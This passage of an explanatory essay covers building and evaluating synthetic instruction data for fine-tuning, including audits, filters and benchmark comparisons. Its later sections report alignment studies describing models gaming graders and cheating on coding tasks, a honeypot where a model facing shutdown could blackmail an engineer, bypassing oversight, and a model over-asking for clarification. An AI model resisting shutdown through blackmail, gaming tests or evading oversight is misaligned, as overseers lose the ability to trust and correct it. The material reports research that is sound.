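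Finding one fault in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%. A sample of 300 from the batch above would contain about 12 faulty instructions, so the audit would almost certainly show that the judges had missed some.

A small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. Yang and colleagues audited 30 of their merged examples and passed 14, which puts the true pass rate between about 30% and 64%. That range is wide, but even its upper end is clearly bad. If they had found no faults in the 30 examples, the true fault rate could still have been nearly 10%.

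The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, a clean sample only shows that the fault rate is below about 2%. The reviewer needs the whole record, including the persona, motivation and page, because drift is often invisible in the instruction alone. Even then, a second look is worthwhile, because the hand-labelled car searches contained mistakes.

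A second sample, from the rejected instructions, shows how many good ones the checks are deleting. The aim here is to estimate a share, so the sample size comes from a different formula. For a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, in the worst case of a share near one half, it is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 items. *DSEffi-Bench* tested its judges on this many items at each stage, and two people labelled every item independently. Their agreement was 0.93 on questions and 0.71 on answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

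### The cost of filtering too much

Strict filters delete good data, and they tend to delete the same kind each time. A threshold of three points would have removed 38% of the Chatbot Arena requests, including many that were merely simple. An assistant trained on the rest would have few simple questions to learn from.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images and text, tried removing examples by difficulty and by length. Both filters lowered the model's performance, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety among the answers, so it kept all 583,000 examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which builds a dataset for training reasoning models, generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. No filter did better than sampling from all the answers, but choosing the questions carefully brought some of the paper's largest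 gains.

Studies of larger datasets are also discouraging. Diddee and Ippolito's *Chasing Random* (2024) found that popular selection methods often failed to beat a random subset consistently, and that selecting could cost more than training on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods in which a model scores its own data on two datasets of about a million examples. It reports similar results, and found that variety mattered more than quality scores. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many methods do worse as the amount of data grows.

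Other results favour filtering. In *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a model trained on 500,000 coding examples chosen by a judge did better than one trained on 500,000 random ones. Choosing examples whose code passed automatic tests helped only marginally. *S³-R1* (2026), a model that answers questions by searching step by step, did worse without the check that removed noisy and unsolvable questions. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), filtering with DeepSeek-V3 generally beat random filtering, and the researchers suggest that quality matters most when data is scarce.

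These results are roughly compatible if filtering helps most when many examples are broken. Once those are gone, ranking the rest by a general score helps less and can reduce variety. A persona-and-motivation dataset has faults to remove, so the judges for missing information and drift are probably worth using despite the examples they discard, but there is much less reason to require a score of seven out of seven.

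Repair can save some of what a filter would delete, as when Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the answers in their pairs. Storing every rejected instruction with the name of the check that removed it also lets a developer restore the good ones if the second audit shows that one check was too strict.

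## Testing whether the data improves the trained model

Filters and diversity scores describe the instructions but don't show whether they make a better assistant. To find that out, a developer has to train a model on the instructions and compare it with models trained on other data. Zhu and colleagues ran several such comparisons with SynthQuestions, all on small open models from 2024, and some were much fairer than others.

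### What to keep the same

A fair test changes one thing at a time. *OpenDataArena* (2025) ranks more than 120 fine-tuning datasets by training the same few base models on each, with the same settings and tests. This shows which finished dataset works best for a given model, but not why, because the datasets differ in size, subjects and the source of their answers.

To test one part of a pipeline, a developer also needs to keep the number of examples and the response writer the same. The response writer alone can make a large difference. Jiang and colleagues took 100,000 instructions from Magpie, the dataset made without web pages, and replaced Llama 3 70B's answers with GPT-4o-mini's, leaving the instructions unchanged. Training on the new answers raised Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 23.62 to 32.61 and its Arena-Hard score from 13.98 to 27.97.

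Two datasets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. The average turn in SynthQuestions is 2.3 times as long as in OpenHermes, so 100,000 examples from SynthQuestions give a model far more text than 100,000 from OpenHermes. Matching the total number of tokens, as Patel and colleagues did for FineInstructions, avoids this mismatch.

Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so it's worth repeating each run with different random seeds. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained models on two versions of a dataset, three times each. The better version led by 7.2, 6.5 and 3.3 points on the same test, so the largest lead was more than twice the smallest. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

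### A million examples on Llama 3 8B

These are the main results for Llama 3 8B. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length, and a dash means Zhu and colleagues report no score.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions, 1 million | 18.87 | 15.4 | 57.05 | 70.53 | 22.71 |
| MAmmoTH2, 10 million | 18.5 | 16.6 | 43.94 | 70.4 | 35.8 |
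| WildChat, 652,000 | 14.62 | 8.7 | – | 48.75 | – |
| OpenHermes, 1 million | 9.94 | 4.4 | – | 67.02 | – |
| GenQA, 10 million | 9.05 | 3.0 | – | 43.13 | – |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 22.92 | 20.6 | 74.08 | 80.6 | 29.1 |

The model trained on SynthQuestions did clearly better than those trained on WildChat, OpenHermes and GenQA (which a model generated from a handful of prompts). It roughly tied with the MAmmoTH2 model on AlpacaEval and GSM8K, led on IFEval and fell well behind on MATH. The MAmmoTH2 model used for the two judged benchmarks had also been trained on other maths and code datasets. Meta's version, which had more data and preference training, beat the SynthQuestions model on every test in the table.

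Most of the rival scores come from earlier publications, so the training settings probably differed. Jiang and colleagues report an AlpacaEval score of 12.89 for OpenHermes 2.5 with the same base model, three points higher than in the table above. Part of the gap may come from a mix-up between versions, because Zhu and colleagues label the same row "OpenHermes2.5" in one table and "OpenHermes" in another.

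They also write that their model came first or second among models trained on open data in every test with fixed answers. That is true only in the shorter of their two tables. In the full table, models trained on three other datasets beat it on MMLU, though by less than a point. On IFEval, MATH and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, only one rival has a score, so the SynthQuestions model couldn't have come lower than second.

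A more useful comparison is with RealQuestions, the 29,000 selected real requests. Llama 3 8B scored 16.77 on AlpacaEval when trained on them and 2.1 points higher when trained on the million synthetic instructions, a difference within the margin of error. This comparison is also imperfect, because it's unclear whether the same model wrote the answers for both sets. Still, it suggests that a developer who already has 29,000 good requests should test how much the synthetic ones add.

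### Equal-sized sets on Qwen2.5

Zhu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on Qwen2.5, using 100,000 random examples from each dataset.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SynthQuestions | 16.03 | 17.25 | 48.68 | 79.91 | 41.22 |
| 7B, OpenHermes | 9.85 | 16.09 | 48.08 | 78.62 | 29.80 |
| 7B, MAmmoTH2 | 6.72 | 11.38 | 41.61 | 68.02 | 35.48 |
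| 7B, GenQA | 6.23 | 11.33 | 42.21 | 72.63 | 29.74 |
| 14B, SynthQuestions | 22.22 | 24.33 | 58.03 | 87.49 | 44.96 |
| 14B, OpenHermes | 13.21 | 24.89 | 51.02 | 85.14 | 36.82 |

The most impressive result is on MATH, where the 7B model scored nearly six points higher with SynthQuestions than with MAmmoTH2. MATH problems have known answers, so this result didn't depend on a GPT-4 judge. On Llama 3 8B, however, MAmmoTH2 was far ahead when it had ten times as many examples as SynthQuestions. On GPQA, the 7B model scored lower with SynthQuestions (28.12) than with OpenHermes (32.32).

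The datasets still had different response writers, so the table compares instructions and answers together. Good answers with clear working could account for much of the lead in maths.

### How length affects a judge

SynthQuestions beat OpenHermes on AlpacaEval's raw win rate by 6.2 points with the 7B model and 9.0 points with the 14B model. After the correction for answer length, it led by 1.2 points with the 7B model and trailed by 0.6 points with the 14B model. Most of the raw advantage therefore came with longer answers.

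A length correction estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long. In the version that Doan and colleagues use, $P$ is the probability that the first model's answer wins, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the two answers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2}$$

Fitting this model to the judge's verdicts gives $a$ and $b$. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so the corrected win rate is $1/(1+e^{-a})$. AlpacaEval corrects for length on a similar principle.

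Judges don't always favour the longer answer. Doan and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on answers from a model that knew the user's persona, and another on answers from a model that didn't. The first copy's replies had a median length of 195 words, against 497 for the second, and the judge preferred them 57.0% of the time. Correcting for length lowered the estimated preference rate to 48.8%. That correction extrapolates a long way when one model writes less than half as much as the other, so it makes sense to report both rates along with the lengths.

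Length can also be a sign of useful content. Across the datasets in *OpenDataArena*, response length was the strongest positive predictor of a dataset's value, particularly in maths and science, though for code shorter responses were better. Prompt complexity was a poor predictor. These are correlations across very different datasets, but the result for prompt complexity casts some doubt on the value of Zhu and colleagues' efforts to make instructions complicated.

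### The preference-training result

The best evidence for the instructions themselves comes from preference training, where Zhu and colleagues varied only the instructions. Each run started from the Llama 3 8B model they had fine-tuned on SynthQuestions and used 100,000 instructions from one of four datasets. Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote all the responses, and the same reward model ranked them.

| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
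|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.15 | 15.4 |
| With MAmmoTH2 instructions | 28.46 | 15.6 |
| With GenQA instructions | 28.52 | 17.4 |
| With OpenHermes instructions | 28.94 | 19.6 |
| With SynthQuestions instructions | 33.81 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, for comparison | 33.18 | 44.5 |

Each of the four sets raised the AlpacaEval score by at least nine points, so most of the improvement came from preference training itself. SynthQuestions raised scores on both benchmarks by about five points more than the next best set, a substantial difference given that only the instructions changed.

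There are reasons to discount these results a little. The AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates, and the starting model had already been trained on SynthQuestions. Arena-Hard may also favour this dataset, because the generator's prompt included criteria adapted from those used to select the benchmark's questions. The small model beat Llama 3 70B Instruct on AlpacaEval by much less than the margin of error, and trailed it by nearly 20 points on Arena-Hard.

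### More examples, small gains

On Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval scores rose steadily with dataset size. Training on a sample of 100,000 instructions gave a score of 15.63, and training on the full million gave 18.87 with the length correction or 19.15 without it. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the 15.63 is length-corrected, but either way the gain is about one point each time the data doubles.

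The results for Qwen2.5-7B are nearly flat.

| Examples | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Standard error of the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17.25 | 16.03 | 1.10 |
| 200,000 | 17.89 | 14.64 | 1.06 |
| 400,000 | 18.19 | 16.04 | 1.11 |

Four times as much data raised the corrected score by less than one point and left the raw score unchanged. Chance could easily produce this result, which Zhu and colleagues call a positive relation with scale. They had not yet trained Qwen on the larger sets.

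The data's effect on a stronger model is hard to predict. *OpenDataArena* reports that a better base model, Qwen3-8B, started from a higher level and was less easily harmed by noisy data. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of Web Reconstruction, the dataset's lead over a mixture of older datasets grew with model size, from almost nothing at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.1 points on AlpacaEval at 14 billion. Neither result covers models close to today's best.

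The score after fine-tuning may also be a poor guide if reinforcement learning comes next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that high scores at this stage can reflect simple or repetitive data and don't reliably predict later gains. Its experiments concern maths, where a program can check the answers. A developer who plans further training should compare the datasets again afterwards.

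### What the grounding test removed

To test their central idea, Zhu and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions from example requests alone. In one version, they chose the examples at random from RealQuestions. In the other, they picked one request from RealQuestions and added its nearest neighbours from the larger, unfiltered pool of human requests.

| Training data for Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
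|---|---|---|
| 100,000 grounded instructions | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Ungrounded, similar examples | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| Ungrounded, random examples | 10.64 | 43.77 |

Both ungrounded sets did much worse. They scored about six points lower on AlpacaEval than even the 29,000 real requests, so imitating good requests without new material seems a poor way to get more of them.

But the ungrounded versions removed the document, the persona and the motivation together. They also came from the 70B generator instead of the 8B one, and may not have been filtered in the same way. A larger generator usually helps, though Niklaus and colleagues found exceptions, so the difference in size makes the result for grounding more convincing.

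The documents could account for the whole difference. They add subjects that are absent from the example requests, including maths. Grounded instructions made without the added maths and code pages scored 50.34 on GSM8K, so those pages account for about eight points of the 13-to-15-point gap. The experiment therefore supports grounding as a whole, but gives no evidence that the persona or the motivation contributed.

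### Tests that come closer

Jiang and colleagues removed only the persona and averaged the results over five training runs. The changes were small and mixed. Without the author's profile, AlpacaEval fell from 34.17 to 33.30 and MATH from 24.94 to 24.03, while IFEval rose from 43.55 to 44.69. However, the profile describes the page's author, and two thirds of the requests are for reworking the page, which leaves little for a persona to change.

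Doan and colleagues tested using personas to change only the wording of user requests. A model rewrote the user's messages from existing conversations in the style of a persona. They then fine-tuned Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open Swiss model, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The scores are averages over three runs.

| User's messages | Answers | Median answer, characters | IFEval | GSM8K |
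|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1,131 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Original | New, written without a persona | 2,618 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Restyled | Original | 1,131 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Restyled | New, written with the persona in view | 956 | 69.7 | 67.0 |

Restyling the messages and keeping the old answers lowered the IFEval score by 3.8 points. The improvement appeared only when a model also wrote new answers for the restyled messages. An answer written for one wording may not suit another, so a fair test should have the same model write new answers for every version.

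Even this experiment can't separate the persona's effect on the messages from its effect on the answers. That would take a fifth version, with restyled messages and new answers from a model that hadn't seen the persona.

For agents, Lv and colleagues removed parts of their simulated users and retrained Qwen3.5-27B. The model trained with the complete users scored 80.3% on their benchmark, compared with 78.9% without the background facts that keep a user's answers consistent and 78.2% without the user's flaws and character traits. Removing the flaws and traits also lowered task completion from 76.5% to 70.5%, the same as before training. This is some evidence that detailed users help in long conversations, where an agent has to find out what the person wants, but it may not apply to single requests.

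There is even less evidence on motivation. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, compared matched requests that differed only in whether they included the motivation. For new features, including it raised the success rate by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8.2, but the effect wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody trained a model on these requests. The result suggests that a stated reason may help an agent do the task, which is different from using an unstated reason to generate a better request.

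### What the benchmarks leave out

The GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can assess clarity and completeness reasonably well, but the two benchmarks leave three important things largely untested:

- **Factual accuracy.** A judge that doesn't look anything up can miss a fluent invention. GSM8K and MATH check only the final answer to a problem, and multiple-choice tests don't show what a model makes up when it writes freely. A developer could check a sample of claims in the answers against reliable sources.
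- **Clarifying questions.** If a model asks what the basic cleaning package includes, nobody replies, and a judge may prefer a confident analysis with made-up prices. Testing this requires incomplete requests and a score for asking about the right thing.
- **Ordinary users.** Arena-Hard consists of well-defined technical problems, and few people write to an assistant that way.

Doan and colleagues show how to test whether the data improves a model's answers to ordinary users. They took 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, half of them in English, that none of their models had trained on. Two judges from outside the pipeline compared each pair of answers in both orders. At equal length, both judges preferred, in 54.6% to 57.5% of comparisons, the model trained on restyled messages and new answers to the one trained on the original conversations.

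They also lowercased benchmark prompts, removed punctuation and added typos. None of the four versions of the training data made a measurable difference to how well the model handled the altered prompts, so training on casually typed requests may not make a model better at handling them.

Single-message tests such as AlpacaEval also don't cover later turns, so a model can do well on them without ever having to respond to a user's correction. Lv and colleagues analysed 16,000 sessions with agents and found that 75.9% had more than one user message. Users explicitly corrected the agent in 38.7% of those longer sessions. However, half of the 16,000 sessions came from one company's internal logs, and agent work probably involves more correction than ordinary chat does.

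### The missing experiment

To find out what the persona and the motivation add, a developer could build four datasets from the same pages. These invented requests come from a page about repotting lemon trees.

| Generator receives | Example of the extra fields | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | | "How often should I repot a lemon tree?" |
| Document and persona | A student in a rented room | "Can a lemon tree live in a small pot for good?" |
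| Document and motivation | The tree is dropping leaves after a move | "My lemon tree's losing leaves since we moved. Would repotting make it worse?" |
| All three | The student, with the same problem | "Lemon tree's dropping leaves since I moved into halls. Only got a windowsill. Repot it or leave it?" |

The motivation must not reveal who the person is, or the version without a persona will contain one anyway. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

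1. **Use the same 100,000 pages and the same generator** for every version, with the same demonstrations apart from the fields being tested.
2. **Match the length of the prompts.** Ventirozos and colleagues point out that a persona also makes a prompt longer, which can have an effect of its own. A neutral summary of the page could fill the space.
3. **Apply the same checks.** If an instruction fails in one version, drop that page from all four, and report how often each version failed.
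4. **Have one model answer everything**, seeing only the finished instruction.
5. **Train with the same settings and several random seeds.**

Let $S$ be the average score of each version, with $d$, $u$ and $m$ again standing for the document, the user and the motivation. The persona adds $S_{du} - S_d$ without a motivation and $S_{dum} - S_{dm}$ with one. The difference between the two is the interaction:

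$$I = (S_{dum} - S_{dm}) - (S_{du} - S_d)$$

Suppose the scores are 15.0 for the document alone, 15.2 with a persona, 16.0 with a motivation and 17.4 with both. The persona adds only 0.2 points by itself but 1.4 with a motivation, so the interaction is 1.2 points. We would expect roughly this result if a person matters mainly because they want something.

AlpacaEval alone is too small to detect effects of this size. If the errors are independent, a standard error of about 1.1 per score gives the difference between two versions a margin of error of about three points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 7,500 questions instead of AlpacaEval's 805, or somewhat fewer because both models answer the same ones. The interaction involves four scores, so its margin is larger. The developer should add a large set of held-out real messages, along with the tests for accuracy and clarifying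 questions.

The experiment requires a modest amount of computing. Jiang and colleagues needed about nine hours on four A800 graphics processors to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on 100,000 pairs. At that rate, five runs on each of four datasets would take about 180 hours on the same machine.

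## When the seed document is a statement of values

Developers also use generated requests to shape how an assistant behaves. The seed document is then a constitution (a written statement of the values and rules the assistant should follow) or a shorter list of traits. A model reads a rule and writes requests from users in situations where the rule applies. A model then answers the requests with the rule in its prompt, and the developer trains the assistant on the requests and answers without the rule.

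An early version appears in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which used a model to write questions designed to test for five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. One example asks an assistant what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, which comes close to asking outright whether it desires self-preservation. Newer pipelines are designed to produce questions where the rule matters but isn't mentioned.

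### What changes

The imagined user has never read the seed document. A rule like "be honest" doesn't suggest a particular user the way a medical abstract suggests a researcher, so the users and their situations have to come from somewhere else. Here, the motivation also has to make the user want something that the rule affects.

When the seed document is a statement of values, task drift means that the rule no longer applies to the finished request. These invented requests are based on a rule against gaming a measure of success, such as a test or a word count.

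| Request | Does it test the rule? |
|---|---|
| "Would you ever pad an answer to get past a word count?" | It names the rule, so the assistant can simply recite it |
| "The grant form won't take less than 300 words and I've only got 120 about our youth club. Can you get it over the line?" | Yes, because padding would satisfy the form without improving the case |
| "How long are grant applications usually?" | No, the request has drifted |
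| "The form stops at 300 words and I've got 420. Can you cut it?" | No, but it resembles a request that does |

The responder sees the constitution $c$, but the training pair leaves it out:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x, c), \qquad \text{training pair } (x, y)$$

Hiding a web page in this way can train a model to make up facts, but when the hidden text is a statement of values, the developer wants the model to learn it.

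### Constitution questions

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. Three are about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The other two are a preference for six cheeses and a preference for America. The researchers included these two because the original model lacked them and they are easy to measure.

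Claude Opus 4.8 first listed conversation topics where the rules could matter, then wrote questions on each. Its prompt prohibits mentioning the constitution and asks for ordinary, useful requests rather than obvious tests. The questions must be self-contained, with only the context a real user would need to give. They should give the assistant a chance to follow a rule without forcing a slogan or a refusal. One question is "What's the creamiest cheese I can add to a bowl of chili?" In another, the user says their tests check only that the target isn't empty and asks whether that counts as verification.

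After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b answer the questions with the constitution in its prompt. Three checks followed, all by Claude Opus 4.8:

1. **The answer.** A judge marks each rule as followed, violated or not applicable, and also decides whether the answer helped. Answers that break no rule and help the user stay.
2. **The reasoning.** A second judge reads the model's private reasoning and drops the pair if the reasoning relies on OpenAI's built-in content policy. Otherwise the model would practise following that policy instead of the constitution.
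3. **Missing context.** A third judge drops questions that nobody could answer truthfully without more information.

This left 2,052 constitution questions, which the researchers mixed with 2,052 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems.

The first check could use the "not applicable" verdict to detect drift, but it doesn't. A question intended to test the rule on gaming could drift until that rule no longer applied, and the pair would still pass. Recording the intended rule with each question and requiring a verdict other than "not applicable" on that rule would fix this. Counting the verdicts would also show whether some rules had hardly any questions.

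The third check also has a drawback, because it drops questions that are likely to lead a model to invent plausible details, and those are some of the best tests of honesty. A developer could keep a few of them and pair them with answers that state the limits of the model's knowledge.

An answer may name the rule even when the question doesn't. The published answer about chili recommends cream cheese, then lists all six cheeses on the model's "liked" list. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) told the model that wrote their answers not to disclose its traits. Khursheed and colleagues addressed the problem during a later stage of reinforcement learning, where the judge counted an answer as unhelpful if it cited the rules unprompted.

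After the full training, which also included synthetic documents about the constitution, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also cheated less on single-message tasks that describe an exploitable grading method. But they cheated about as often as the original model on a set of programming tasks that can't be passed honestly.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models in programming environments that rewarded cheating, with constitution questions making up about a quarter of each training step. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric, yet the models cheated no less. Practicing a rule in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it while writing code, at least when breaking the rule is rewarded.

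### Positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, then on chat data that demonstrated those traits. For the chat data, Gemini 3.1 Pro took one trait at a time, invented a scenario in which that trait should affect the response, and turned the scenario into a user's message.

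A critique stage then checked whether the scenario was realistic and would test the trait naturally. The team found it useful to include an answer written without special instructions. If that answer was full of platitudes, the request probably allowed a generic reply, and the critic could revise the request so that its details mattered. This is a better test than reading the request alone, because a dilemma can look difficult and still have a stock answer.

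With the trait in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each finished request. It then revised the answer in a separate conversation. Finally, a model judge removed unrealistic or poor examples, and an embedding comparison removed requests that were too similar.

A dataset can be bad even when each example in it is good. To teach "appropriate agency", the team generated underspecified requests with answers that asked for clarification. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" If every request in the data calls for a trait, a model can fit the data by always displaying that trait, and nothing in training corrects the mistake.

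A filter that keeps only requests to which the rule applies therefore makes this problem worse. The remedy is to also include requests to which it doesn't apply, with plain answers. The Google DeepMind team mixed in ordinary chat data, which also helped preserve skills that the synthetic requests didn't exercise, such as using tools. Maiya and colleagues combined requests written for each trait with LIMA, a small general dataset. Near misses, such as the request to shorten a grant application, should be especially useful because they show where the rule stops applying.

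The team also looked for recurring habits in the answers. A model listed habits it found in batches of examples, the team merged the lists, and a judge counted each habit in a larger sample. One common habit was to open by validating the user's emotions. Removing those examples and retraining lowered the rate of this habit in the model's own answers from 26% to 20%. The change made little difference to how often the model endorsed a deluded user's beliefs, so a test of that behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed the habit.

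The chat data consisted of single requests for advice, but training on it improved results on all four safety tests, which included long conversations with an adversarial user and tasks using tools. The team describes the gains as mild to significant. This is more encouraging than the programming result from Khursheed and colleagues, but the projects differ in too many ways to say why. Gemini 3 Flash is a much stronger model than gpt-oss-20b, and a stronger model wrote and revised its training answers.

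### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The clearest evidence on which requests carry over comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, test scenarios that offer a model an improper way to reach its goal. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds emails it could use to blackmail the engineer over an affair.

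The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the tests. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation in the scenario. In another version, they gave the answering model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules. They removed these instructions before training but kept the answers, which contained more ethical reasoning.

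They also built a very different dataset, called difficult advice, in which the user has the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of honeypot.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
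| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Honeypots, answers with better reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on either of the last two datasets gave equally good results on the honeypots, but training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment kept separate from the training data. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test useless for detecting misbehaviour while leaving most of the misbehaviour in place.

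Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

### How much of the credit belongs to the requests

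Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice requests from the constitution in stages. Claude listed relevant principles, several types of request for each principle, and a scenario for each type. It then wrote the user's message and a system prompt that sets up the assistant's role. After seeing a trial response, Claude rewrote the request to sound more human and avoid common patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name.

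The guidance for rewriting covers an easily missed kind of drift. Some system prompts described the assistant as having tools or information it plainly lacked. The assistant then explained that it couldn't do what the prompt described, and never addressed the dilemma.

The published example, which the researchers say they chose at random, doesn't entirely follow the guidance. A security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The architect describes the attacks, the board's panic and a past blackout, and never mentions a principle. But the system prompt includes an instruction to maintain "appropriate human oversight of critical decisions", which reveals the principle. The user's message is also long and well organised, two of the faults that the rewriting was supposed to fix.

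Skipping the rewriting of requests raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the final step, in which Claude revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution, raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training. So the requests made good answers possible, but had little effect on misbehaviour without those answers.

This also complicates the comparison with honeypots, because the two datasets differed in both their requests and how their answers were written. A fairer test would give the honeypot answers the same final revision, then compare the models on the separate assessment.

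The advice data was also closer to the tests than it first appears. The pipeline began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests", and Claude picked principles relevant to that behaviour. The data therefore covered the same underlying problem in new situations. The experiment doesn't show that advice on unrelated principles would have worked.

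Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, reused the recipe and added a control. They generated one dataset from Claude's constitution and another, through nearly the same pipeline, from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. They then trained small add-ons for a 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The constitution add-ons made the model harder to talk into harmful answers, while the handbook add-ons made it easier, so the benefit must have come from the values in the data and not from its format. However, about nine-tenths of each dataset was fictional stories, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the advice requests alone.

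Their pipeline lost just over half of its scenarios. It started with 40 principles, ten types of request for each principle and ten situations for each type. Of these 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 became finished records. The generator refused to draft about a tenth of the requests, and filters removed others for naming a particular AI product or repeating stock phrases. A third of the system prompts had begun with the label "Deployment context:". The pipeline also required scores of at least 9 out of 10 for agreement with the constitution and 8 for realism.

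### Choosing users and situations

These results favour choosing users for whom the same principle matters in a setting unlike the test. In a test about an AI facing shutdown, the underlying question is whether a good goal justifies going around the people in charge. The treasurer of a village hall has a similar problem when a plumber needs paying today but the second signatory is on holiday. So does a site manager who can only pour the concrete on time by skipping the steel inspection. Both can ask for help without mentioning AI or oversight, and a good answer has to explain why the check exists and what they can do without bypassing it.

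The setting of the request should vary as well. Kutasov and colleagues took existing training conversations, added descriptions of tools that the assistant didn't need, and made the system prompts more varied. The users' messages stayed the same, yet the model improved slightly faster on the honeypots. Many developers could easily make this change, and it may help where training on plain conversation doesn't generalize to tool use.

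To test whether the training carries over to new situations, a developer should exclude a whole kind of situation from the training data, such as every request involving money or every task with tools. A random tenth of the generated requests would share its principles, types and phrasing with the rest, so a model could do well on it after learning only those. Repeatedly adjusting the data to improve results on one fixed test gradually causes the same problem. The Google DeepMind team therefore preferred to tune its method against an auditing model that changed its approach during each conversation.
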